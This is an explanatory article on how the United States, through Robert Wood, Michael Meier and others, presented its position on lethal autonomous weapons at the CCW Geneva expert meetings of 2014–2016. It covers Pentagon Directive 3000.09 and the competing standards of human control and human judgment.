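# Robert Wood and US statements on autonomous weapons at the Geneva expert meetings, 2014–2016

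## What were the Geneva meetings, and who spoke there for the United States?

Between 2014 and 2016, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon, met three times in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are, loosely, weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, though states did not agree on a definition in those years. The United States took part in all three meetings, asked for the talks to continue, and considered it too early to discuss a ban. Robert A. Wood was the US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, for most of this period, but he arrived three months after the first meeting. Two other officials, Stephen Townley and Michael W. Meier, gave the US opening statements. Wood's own statements on the subject are few, and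 readers can easily confuse them with the delegation's.

### The treaty and its procedure

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text holds general provisions, and separate protocols hold the rules on particular weapons. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five protocols, which cover weapons that injure with undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. The fourth, on blinding lasers, came up often in the talks on autonomous weapons because states had adopted it in 1995 as a pre-emptive ban. States that have joined the treaty are called High Contracting Parties. There were 118 in 2014, when autonomous weapons were a new subject for the CCW, and 123 in 2016.

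The CCW's High Contracting Parties decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, pointed out that a single state could have blocked the talks on autonomous weapons before they began. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. The consensus rule favours governments that do not want a new treaty, but it has also led frustrated governments to negotiate treaties outside the CCW. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, recalled two cases. After the CCW adopted what campaigners considered a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada started the process that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. After the CCW failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started a similar process that led to a separate convention in 2008.

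All three meetings on autonomous weapons were "informal meetings of experts", which had no power to negotiate. Delegates listened to invited specialists, commented and asked questions. The chair then wrote a report under his own responsibility, which no state had to endorse. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the CCW's formal working body, and states can instruct it to agree recommendations or negotiate text. According to Wareham, the CCW had usually worked through such groups for two decades, on subjects from landmines to cluster munitions. Both kinds of meeting were open to states outside the treaty and to non-governmental organisations. In practice, a GGE differed because its key documents were translated into the official UN languages, which helps smaller delegations, and because it was expected to produce something. Campaigners were asking for a GGE as early as 2014.

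### How the talks began

Governments first debated autonomous weapons together at the UN Human Rights Council, where Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report on 30 May 2013 that called for a moratorium on the weapons. Twenty states responded. According to Wareham, the United States was among those that wanted the CCW to take up the matter, along with Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, so a preference for the CCW did not by itself show what a government hoped the talks would produce.

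The United States explained this preference more clearly in later statements. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Meier (2015) called the CCW the relevant framework because it was a forum focused on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), a statement of 16 April 2015, accepted that human rights law and national law would also be relevant to any use of autonomous weapons for policing, border control or crowd control.

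Sixteen states backed the CCW as the forum in October 2013, at meetings of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was to chair the CCW's annual meeting that November and signalled that he would propose a mandate. The High Contracting Parties adopted one by consensus on 15 November. It provided for four days of informal talks on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", followed by a chair's report on the discussion. It did not mention a ban, a definition or any further step.

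The states renewed the mandate twice. On 13 November 2014, Meier (2014), in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, asked for at least five days of talks in the coming year. The states agreed to "up to five days", according to the mandate published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), and otherwise kept the earlier formula almost unchanged. The November 2015 mandate went a little further by allowing the third meeting to agree, again by consensus, on recommendations for the December 2016 Review Conference, where members periodically review the treaty and set its further work.

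| Dates | Chair | States attending | US opening statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France | 87 | Stephen Townley |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 90 | Michael W. Meier |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 94 | Michael W. Meier |

The attendance figures come from Wareham's report on the third meeting. They include states outside the treaty (11 of the 94 in 2016) and one that had signed but not ratified it. The 2014 count is slightly uncertain because Wareham's earlier report gives 87 in one place and 86 in another.

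### The US speakers

Stephen Townley, a State Department official, led the eight-person US delegation at the first meeting, in May 2014, and gave its opening statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. None of the US statements at that meeting can be Wood's, because he did not take up his Geneva post until 13 August.

Much of what the delegation said later that week survives less directly, in Wareham's report on the first meeting. The report draws on notes that she took with a colleague, two students and staff of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The notes attribute remarks to "the US" without naming a speaker, and they mix short quotations with paraphrase. They are also rough in places. In one passage, a US delegate warns that an unethical party might put a weapon on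 a "rumba" in a garage, presumably a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The note-takers also had a side in the argument, and the report describes the US opening statement as relatively weak. The notes are still useful because they are detailed and record several US arguments with which the campaign disagreed, but they are better evidence of the points the delegation made than of its exact words.

For the second and third meetings, official US transcripts credit Meier with the opening statements of 13 April 2015 and 11 April 2016, the latter titled *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016). They give his name but not his post. In November 2014 Meier told the High Contracting Parties that it was his tenth year of taking part in the CCW, and that he had worked on the negotiations over cluster munitions and over mines other than anti-personnel mines. He thus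 had about a decade of experience with the treaty when Wood arrived.

Apart from the opening statements, most US statements do not name the speaker. The statement of 16 April 2015 on policing and human rights carries only the heading "U.S. Delegation". So do the 2016 statements on human judgment, weapons reviews and ethics, although one contains the words "when I refer to", so an individual was clearly speaking. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists the United States in the opening debate and in the closing session on the way ahead, without naming a speaker for either. An archived web index of CCW statements by the U.S. Delegation names Wood in one of its ten entries, a General Assembly speech about other weapons of mass destruction.

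It is not clear why the ambassador did not give the opening statements. Custom does not explain it, since several other countries' disarmament ambassadors spoke in the opening exchange of 2016. One plausible explanation is that the United States sent specialists. Wareham noted that it was among the states with delegations of more than six people that year, several of whom had come from their capitals. An official with Meier's background would have been an obvious choice to speak for such a group. Meier's role is not evidence that Wood was absent or took no interest.

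### What Wood said himself

Before coming to Geneva, Wood had been deputy spokesperson of the State Department and the second-ranking official at the US missions to the European Union in Brussels and to international organisations in Vienna. He represented the United States at the Conference on Disarmament until October 2021, and in 2022 moved to a senior post at the US mission to the UN in New York, which he held until January 2025. The Conference on Disarmament is a standing forum for negotiating arms control treaties. Like the CCW, it meets in Geneva, but it has its own membership and agenda, and his title there did not automatically make Wood the US speaker in the CCW.

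Wood's one documented statement on autonomous weapons from these years is a speech he gave to the First Committee in New York on 22 October 2014, ten weeks into the job. *69th UNGA First Committee Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (Wood, 2014) also covers the arms trade, landmines, small arms and shoulder-fired missiles. Two paragraphs concern the CCW, and only the second discusses LAWS. Wood said the United States was pleased with the interest in the May meeting, which had let governments begin to educate themselves and each other. It thought the discussion should continue in the CCW and was working with other members on a mandate for 2015. He said it was "still too early to determine where these discussions might or should lead". In his view, further expert talks on the policy, technical, legal and operational challenges of autonomy, and on the comprehensive review of weapon systems,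 could support a framework within which states might address their concerns about new weapons with varying degrees of autonomy.

Wood was cautious in that paragraph. He did not explicitly reject a ban, mention the US military's own directive on autonomy, or say how much human control a weapon should have. The closest he came to a proposal was a reference to reviewing weapons, which the delegation developed in Geneva over the next eighteen months. Elsewhere in the speech he said that the United States was looking for ways that would ultimately allow it to join the 1997 landmine treaty. The United States belonged to the CCW and all five of its protocols, but it was still outside the landmine treaty, which other governments had made when the CCW disappointed them.

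Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2015* (2015) lists five speeches by Wood in October 2015, on nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, outer space, regional security, and other disarmament measures. He may have mentioned autonomous weapons in passing in one of them. But the subject belonged in the debate on conventional weapons, and Christopher L. Buck spoke for the United States in that debate on 26 October, according to the United Nations' *Worrying Trends on ‘Conventional Weapons Horizon’, Speaker Tells First Committee*. Tracy Hall did so in October 2016, according to the United Nations' *Spotlighting Human Costs of Wide-spread Arms Transfers*.

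The UN summary of Hall's speech contains nothing about autonomous weapons, but this is weak evidence that Hall did not raise them. The summary of Buck's speech also omits them, yet the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Buck did raise them, saying that the United States looked forward to a "robust program of work for 2016". UN press officers condense speeches heavily and could easily have left a short reference out of the 2016 summary too.

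The Review Conference, held in Geneva on 12–16 December 2016, was the most senior CCW gathering of this period. It agreed to formalize the talks, as Human Rights Watch (2016) announced on the final day. The United States was one of ten vice-presidents and spoke in the general debate and in both main committees. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) lists the US speaker each time only as "Mr.", which could mean Wood, Meier or any of several colleagues, so those speeches can be attributed only to the delegation.

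It is unclear how much even the 2014 speech reveals about Wood. An ambassador speaks for his government and answers for its position whether or not he drafted it or would have chosen it. The wording also suggests that US officials worked from a shared text. On 21 May 2014, before Wood was in post, a US official told the Arms Control Association that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading". Three weeks after Wood's speech, Meier called it "premature to decide where these discussions might or should ultimately lead", and he used nearly the same words the following April. Buck's 2015 speech repeated Wood's description of the CCW as an instrument "able to bring together states with diverse national security concerns".

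Four officials, one of them unnamed, were evidently working from common language, some of which predated Wood's appointment. Wood's wording in his October 2014 speech also suggests this. He said "I" when he welcomed progress on the Arms Trade Treaty, but in the paragraph on autonomous weapons he referred only to "the United States", its delegation or "we". The speech is good evidence of what the US government wanted on the record at the time and of Wood's readiness to deliver it, but not of whether he found the position persuasive.

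## What did the United States say about its own directive and about human control?

US officials in Geneva took their common language on human control from a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Ashton B. Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive, which took effect on 21 November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive is an internal instruction that binds the US armed forces and the rest of the Department of Defense, so US delegates who cited it were describing how their own government would handle a proposal for such a weapon, not making a promise to other states.

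### What the directive requires

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a ...". Some autonomous weapons are human-supervised, meaning an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, for example after a malfunction. These weapons still count as autonomous because they select their own targets unless someone stops them. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that a human operator has selected.

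The semi-autonomous class is broader than its name suggests. These weapons may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer themselves to the target, provided a human keeps control of the decision about which targets to engage. The class also includes "fire and forget" munitions that lock on to a target only after launch. Human selection then depends on tactics, with the crew firing at a time and place where the seeker will probably find only the intended target. The glossary does not define a "specific target group", so it is hard to draw an exact line between a missile sent against a chosen convoy and one sent to look for vehicles of a certain type.

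Some uses of these weapons can go ahead under the department's ordinary acquisition procedures, without special approval from senior officials.

| Class of weapon | Who selects the target | Uses exempt from special senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A human operator | Lethal and non-lethal force; on an unmanned platform, the weapon must not choose new targets if communications fail |
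| Human-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Local defence of manned installations and platforms against sudden or massed attacks, but not selecting humans as targets |
| Any autonomous | The weapon | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack |

Any other use needs the approval of three people: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The directive does not forbid an unsupervised weapon that searches for tanks or a supervised one that selects people as targets, but either would have to pass both reviews.

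Before development, the three officials must ensure that the design allows commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force". The weapon must complete an engagement within the time its operators intended, or else end it or request human input. The officials also need a testing plan, safeguards against failure and tampering, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must verify that the design and safeguards work under realistic conditions, that operators are trained and can readily understand the controls, and that the legal review is complete.

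The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements, except the legal review, in cases of "urgent military operational need". On its face, the waiver covers even the check on human judgment. But the main body of the directive also includes the general rule that weapons must allow such judgment, and the waiver clause does not mention that rule.

The directive's testing rules also apply to exempt weapons. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges in complex surroundings. If engineers later change the system, testers must repeat the checks to make sure the change has not damaged a safety feature. The main purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force damages people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. The directive does not cover cyber systems, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

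### How the delegation used it in Geneva

Townley mentioned the directive in his opening statement of May 2014, while arguing that states need robust policies. The delegation explained it in more detail the next day, according to the campaigners' notes in Wareham's report. A US delegate described rigorous verification and testing, and said that the aim was to minimise failures and their unintended consequences. The delegate also said that people exercised judgment at every stage, from development and fielding to use, including the decision to deploy a weapon in particular circumstances.

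The notes also mention an "abort kill switch" that could make a weapon destroy itself or hold its fire in unexpected conditions. That goes further than the directive, which does not mention self-destruction. The directive requires a way to deactivate functions, and it requires weapons to break off an engagement or seek human input when they cannot finish in time. The delegate may have been describing engineering practice, or the note-takers may have compressed a longer answer.

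Another remark from that meeting explains why the United States gave so much weight to the earlier stages. A US delegate said that "weapons systems don't make decisions" and that people set the criteria against which the machine matches what it senses. If that is right, people who exercise judgment in advance are exercising it over the force that results, but only if they can foresee what the machine will do. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told the same meeting that nobody could determine how an autonomous weapon would behave in unanticipated circumstances against an adaptive enemy. The directive requires weapons to function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". If Sharkey was right, reviewers who applied that requirement honestly would have to reject many of the weapons that the approval process exists to consider.

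In April 2015 Meier said that the directive did not establish a US position on the future development of lethal autonomous weapons, and that "it neither encourages nor prohibits the development of such future systems". The United States became known for this wording in the talks, and Meier repeated it almost exactly a year later. He presented the directive as a set of requirements on top of the normal acquisition process, with senior approval, technical criteria and named offices responsible for oversight.

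"Nor prohibits" is accurate, because every kind of autonomous weapon that the directive covers has some route to approval. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, has published the same interpretation in an article on myths about autonomous weapons. The directive's exclusion of human targets only limits an exemption from review by senior officials, so weapons that target people must go through that review but are not banned.

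"Neither encourages" is more open to argument. Six days after the directive appeared, Mark Gubrud objected in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that it set a presumption that the United States would develop and use these weapons. He quoted an instruction that commanders "shall" use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in accordance with the directive, but that clause reads more naturally as a rule about how to use the weapons than as an order to use them. Other clauses support his objection better. The directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to set research priorities for autonomy in weapons, and requires commanders to integrate such systems into mission planning and identify needs they might meet. Much of this could refer to semi-autonomous weapons already in service, and two rounds of senior review do little to encourage development. Still, "neither encourages"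 barely conveys that the department was preparing for a future in which it would have these weapons.

Meier's sentence committed the United States only to a procedure. It left open whether the country would build such weapons, for what purposes, and what the three officials would refuse. The department could also rewrite the procedure without asking anyone in Geneva. Wareham recorded in 2016 that Egypt saw a contradiction in governments having policies on weapons they said did not exist, but a review process can sensibly come before the thing it reviews. Other governments did address substance. The Netherlands announced at the same meeting that it did not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, though it declined to back a moratorium. The United States could have set a similar limit without accepting a ban, but it chose not to.

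### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Most participants used the Dutch phrase "meaningful human control". According to Wareham, only India and the United States seemed hesitant about it at the end of the 2014 meeting. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in its own directive. In his 2016 opening statement, Meier explained that many delegations and experts had found "meaningful human control" subjective and therefore hard to understand. He also suggested that the term put the emphasis in the wrong place, because the relationship between human and machine runs through the whole development and use of a weapon and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target".

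The delegation explained the phrase the following afternoon, 12 April, in the session on working definitions. It spoke for almost ten minutes, longer than any other government that afternoon, according to the speaker log in the United Nations' *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). Wareham reported that the three-page statement set out how people could exercise such judgment in using "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including potential LAWS". The standard was thus meant to cover existing weapons such as homing missiles as well as weapons not yet built.

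The United States argued centrally that no "one size fits all" level of human control exists and that states need "flexible policy standards". Ray Acheson, who wrote for Reaching Critical Will and favoured a ban, quoted both phrases in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (2016). The United States explained its reasoning more clearly in a later official paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). In its view, the key issue was whether machines help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Control at the moment of attack would then be one way to do this, and not always the best one.

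A warship's crew facing a salvo of missiles might not react in time if it had to approve each interception. The crew exercises its judgment earlier, when it decides whether to switch the system on, in which waters and against which kinds of object, and the designers exercise theirs earlier still. A weapon sent into a city to look for fighters is different because the facts that bear on whether an attack is lawful can change between launch and impact. Unlike a single rule about approving each shot, a standard that varied with the circumstances could treat the two cases differently.

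### The case for control over each attack

Campaigners argued that the choices people make during design and testing, though important, could not replace a human decision about the attack itself. Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, made this argument from the first meeting onwards. According to Wareham, Thomas Nash of Article 36 said in 2014 that the principles behind international humanitarian law require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". In Article 36's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), Nash spoke of wider social unease about the erosion of human control over violence.

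Nash's colleague Richard Moyes addressed the definitions session on 12 April, finishing about 25 minutes before the US delegation began. He proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as systems with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control. Such control would need predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the objective and the context, timely human judgment and action, and a framework for accountability. This somewhat weakens Meier's complaint that "meaningful human control" was confined to the moment of attack, since predictable technology depends on design and testing, and accountability continues after the attack. Moyes would not, however, accept good design and testing without timely human judgment afterward.

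On the opening day of the 2016 meeting, Human Rights Watch (2016) and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic published a paper on human control that included a moral argument. They wrote that humans should make decisions to use force because humans have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. They argued that such judgment takes more than analysing data on past lawful and unlawful attacks, and that a machine would have great difficulty exercising it however much data it could process.

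That last claim is a forecast about technology, and it is the weakest part of the case. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the same meeting in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what technology cannot do today. This objection does not address the moral claim that a person should make the decision even if a machine could make it well. It also does not answer Norway's legal point, raised that week, that many core rules of humanitarian law presume human judgment in the decision-making process. The United States could accept Norway's point too, but would add that the judgment might come before launch.

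Much of the disagreement is already visible in the directive. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires that "human control is retained" over the decision to select targets, which is close to what campaigners wanted for every weapon. But the Pentagon used that test to classify weapons and decide which needed senior review, while campaigners wanted to use it to decide which should be illegal.

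### Is "appropriate" any clearer?

Like the United States, some other countries found "meaningful human control" unclear. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) noted that some considered it vague and unhelpful. Even Germany, which insisted on human control, had asked in 2014 what the term meant. But the US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no clearer. Every weapon has to meet it, yet the directive's glossary defines "failures" and "regression testing" and leaves it out. Acheson complained that it was unclear how much judgment the United States thought an individual attack required.

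Campaigners are not the only ones with such doubts. The US Army War College (2026) published a monograph urging the Pentagon to define clearly what appropriate human judgment means throughout an engagement, more than thirteen years after the phrase became policy. Readers also disagree about what the phrase requires. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay on a West Point website, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani take it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override a weapon when necessary. The 2012 text makes the ability to stop an engagement a defining feature of human-supervised weapons only, although every system needs procedures for turning its functions on and off.

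In one respect, the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vaguer than "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" is also imprecise, but campaigners applied it to each individual attack. "Appropriate levels" is not tied to anything specific and sets no minimum, so an official could decide that no human judgment was needed at the moment of attack. This may be tolerable inside one department, where named officials apply the standard to a particular weapon using test results and legal advice. The standard would be much weaker between states, because each government would decide for itself what was appropriate, and no one else would see the test results or legal advice behind its decision.

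### The 2016 compromise and the later directive

The third meeting ended with wording that both camps could accept. Its recommendations to the Review Conference affirmed the "critical importance" of views on "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force" and on delegating the use of such force. Biontino, the chair, called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment, according to Wareham, who found the phrase awkward.

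The sentence kept the US adjective, "appropriate", but referred to human involvement rather than "judgment" or "control". This conceded little to either side, because the states said only that hearing views on human involvement was critically important, not that any involvement was required. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots nevertheless quoted the sentence with approval that September and called its subject a key topic for the coming talks. Two years later, Human Rights Watch (2018) seemed fairly unconcerned about which adjective was used. It told the new Group of Governmental Experts that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over force, and treated "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" alike as ways of stressing that the control should not be illusory.

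The Department of Defense amended the directive in May 2017 and replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) on 25 January 2023. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, described this as the first major update since 2012 (Scharre 2023). DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon set up a working group to support senior officials' reviews and kept cyber systems outside the policy. The new directive kept the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new text revised the old policy but did not radically change it.

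The 2023 directive was still US policy in May 2026, when the Lieber Institute published Mako and Al-Thani's essay. Its definitions were under discussion that summer. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its vote does not itself amend the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. In Geneva, the dispute over wording had hardly changed. In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or of "human judgment and control". The US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

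## Which weapons did the United States say the talks were about?

The disagreement over human control was partly about which weapons people would have to control. The United States never defined lethal autonomous weapons systems at the three meetings, but it did list weapons it did not mean, and the list became more specific each year.

### The growing list of exclusions

In the opening exchange of May 2014, the US delegation said it would be "imprudent if not impossible" to define the term so early. It urged other governments to think about the likely course of technology, "not images from popular culture", according to Wareham, whose report condenses each country's statement. The request was reasonable, since in the same exchange Brazil's delegate brought up the Golem and Sierra Leone's warned that Frankenstein's monster could come back to haunt its creators. The US delegation also said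 it was there to discuss future technology and not remotely operated systems, which excluded drones from the start. Later that day a US delegate said that current weapons already had varying degrees of autonomy, with "no clean dividing lines".

The subject of the talks is hard to define by degree of autonomy if there are no clean lines between degrees. In April 2015 Meier defined it by date, saying the talks were about "future weapons", which was how he understood the words "emerging technologies" in the mandate. That left out remotely piloted aircraft, "which as their name implies are not autonomous weapons", and all other existing systems. A year later he gave examples of existing systems: homing munitions such as torpedoes, systems that operate in cyberspace, and defensive systems such as Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, and Aegis, which does so from warships.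 Wood had not set this limit in his October 2014 speech.

These weapons have little in common except that they already exist. A person flies a remotely piloted aircraft and chooses what it attacks. A homing torpedo steers itself, but the crew has normally chosen the target, which makes it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The directive does not cover cyber systems. Patriot and Aegis can select targets themselves. Meier listed the cyber and defensive systems as examples of "other existing weapons", so his statement leaves it unclear whether the talks would cover a missile defence system designed ten years later.

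Meier thought other delegations' ideas of autonomous weapons varied too much. Some seemed to equate them with artificial intelligence, meaning machines with "cognitive architectures capable of self-learning", while others used a description broad enough to include rudimentary computer-enabled weapons. CNAS's *Postgame* (2015), written by an observer at that year's meeting, had described a similar range of views. Some states counted many existing drones as autonomous weapons, others counted only systems that select and engage targets autonomously, and a third group counted only adaptive systems with human-level cognition. Meier did not believe that a definition was required "at this stage", but he wanted "a clearer common understanding of the scope".

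Most delegations in 2014 also thought it too early to agree on a definition, and Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian expert, told the 2016 meeting that states usually settle definitions of weapons at the end of treaty negotiations. But a list of exclusions can produce only part of a common understanding, because it establishes that the talks don't cover Aegis without establishing which weapons they do cover. The 2016 meeting went further than Meier had asked and recommended that a Group of Governmental Experts identify the weapons' characteristics and work out a "working definition". The United States had held that a working definition was unnecessary because IHL applies to every weapon, but in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General it acknowledged that disagreement about the weapons' characteristics had led to divergent views about what the talks should produce.

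### A Patriot or Aegis battery in automatic mode

Suppose a Patriot battery is guarding an air base, or an Aegis warship is defending itself, and the crew expects more incoming missiles than it can handle one at a time. The crew switches the system to automatic. The computer then compares what the radar detects with stored criteria and fires at whatever matches, unless an operator stops it.

Under the directive, this is an autonomous weapon system because it selects and engages targets after activation without further human input, and it is human-supervised because the operator can intervene. The Department of Defense could acquire it without the special approval of three senior officials for this use, since it protects a manned base or ship from a saturation attack. If the crew approved each target, the weapon would be operating semi-autonomously. But the definition depends on what a system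 "can" do, so a battery with an automatic mode is arguably still an autonomous weapon when that mode is off.

The US government confirmed the main classification in its 2024 submission. It said that its military wrote the definition after surveying its own practice, and that the definition was "intended to describe weapons like the AEGIS" and the Phalanx, a close-in defence system. It also called Patriot a defensive autonomous weapon system.

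Under Meier's 2016 list, the same battery is not a "lethal autonomous weapon". The two classifications are compatible only if a "lethal autonomous weapons system" is some future kind of "autonomous weapon system". The delegation's reference that week to "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including potential LAWS" fits that reading. But the word "lethal" cannot mark the difference, because in April 2015 the U.S. Delegation had told the second meeting that US policy permitted "human-supervised lethal autonomous weapons" to intercept attacks on manned installations and platforms. Patriot and Aegis belong to that class. The same statement described LAWS as a weapon "that does not currently exist".

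The directive and the 2016 list do not formally contradict each other, but the delegation used its terms in contradictory ways. The directive sorts weapons by what they do, while the list sorts them by whether they are already in service. Under the list, the talks could cover a new weapon that did only what Aegis had done for decades. Outsiders were understandably confused. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, published during the 2016 meeting, gave the directive's wording as the US definition of LAWS, which would have included the systems that Meier had just excluded.

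Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, had warned the 2014 meeting that requiring meaningful human control could call many existing systems into doubt. The United States relied on Patriot and Aegis, so it had good reason to use the exclusion to establish early that no new rule would apply to them.

### How others drew the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, began with the weapons that the United States wanted to set aside. It told the 2014 meeting that no clear line separates automated from autonomous weapons, and proposed looking at "critical functions" (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) so that governments could examine how people control current weapons that perform these functions autonomously. Like the US delegation, the ICRC wanted less science fiction, but it drew the opposite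 conclusion and asked for attention to "science fact", including technology then in development. *Autonomous weapons* (2016), the ICRC's statement to the third meeting, still addressed weapons, old or new, that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

The United Kingdom defined fully autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Such a weapon would understand and apply "higher level intent", meaning what a commander wanted to do and "perhaps more importantly why". It would also have a sophisticated perception of its surroundings and act without human oversight. No existing missile defence system comes close to meeting this definition, and the British delegation said that highly automated weapons should not be part of the discussion.

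Switzerland's working definition covered weapons that can take over "tasks governed by IHL", wholly or partly, from people using force, especially in choosing and attacking targets. It did not require lethality, since a weapon can also use force against property. Meeting the definition did not count against a weapon, because Switzerland thought it premature to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. Canada and New Zealand spoke well of the wider Swiss approach, and even Russia, which offered no definition of its own, called the Swiss one interesting.

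| Approach | What brings a weapon into the discussion | Patriot or Aegis in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| US statement of 2016 | It is a future weapon | Outside |
| Red Cross | It performs critical functions autonomously | Inside, as a case to study |
| United Kingdom | It understands a commander's intent | Outside |
| Switzerland | It takes over tasks governed by IHL | Inside, without being condemned |

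Wareham recorded that India's delegate called the definitions on offer "self-serving" because their sponsors wanted either to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. That is unfair to the Swiss and the ICRC, whose approaches would have exposed weapons to scrutiny without deciding whether to allow them. It is a fairer comment on the British definition, which a government could support while building almost anything. The US list excluded less than the British definition did. It excluded weapons already in service, but a fairly simple new weapon might still count.

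### "Machines do not make decisions"

The United States argued that a weapon only matches inputs to criteria set by people. On this account, no machine fits the British definition, which describes a machine that "would decide" to take or abort an action. The US delegation first made this argument on 13 May 2014, just after Paul Scharre had advised delegates not to anthropomorphize machines. According to the campaigners' notes, it repeated the argument in the closing session as the first of three points it had drawn from the week.

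The US delegation told the session on ethics that weapons remain tools, and that the people who deploy them are responsible for doing so legally and ethically. The next day it said that a human must decide how to program the system, and that it could foresee someone using such a system to commit a criminal attack. By this reasoning, a commander who set a battery to fire at anything in the air and left it running beneath an airline route could not escape responsibility by saying that the computer had chosen the target.

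The directive nevertheless describes weapons that "select" targets. The 2024 US submission came close to reconciling this wording with the US claim by quoting the Pentagon's law of war manual, which says a weapon may make "factual determinations", including whether to fire, while people must make the legal ones. Most English speakers would call determining whether to fire a decision. The US claim makes better sense as a rule about who is responsible for the result than as a description of how the machine works.

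Two groups objected to tying responsibility to the launch of the attack. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control replied to Thilo Marauhn, a German lawyer who had taken that position. It argued that treating the launch as the decisive moment assumes that a human makes the final decision, when the weapon is meant to hand some of that authority to a machine. Human Rights Watch (2016) told the third meeting that there would be an "accountability gap", because under most circumstances no human could be found legally responsible for unlawful harm that the weapons caused.

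The second objection is more serious, but it does not apply to every case. It is weak in the case of the commander beneath the airline route, who chose reckless criteria, and much stronger when the criteria were sensible, the testing was careful, and the weapon still mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle. The delegation acknowledged in 2014 the technical risk of using primitive sensors in cluttered surroundings. Humans may be responsible in such a case, but that does not mean a court could convict any of them, since nobody intended the harm and perhaps nobody was reckless. The same can happen when a guided missile goes astray, as Australia's delegate pointed out, but a weapon that chooses among many possible targets has more ways to go wrong.

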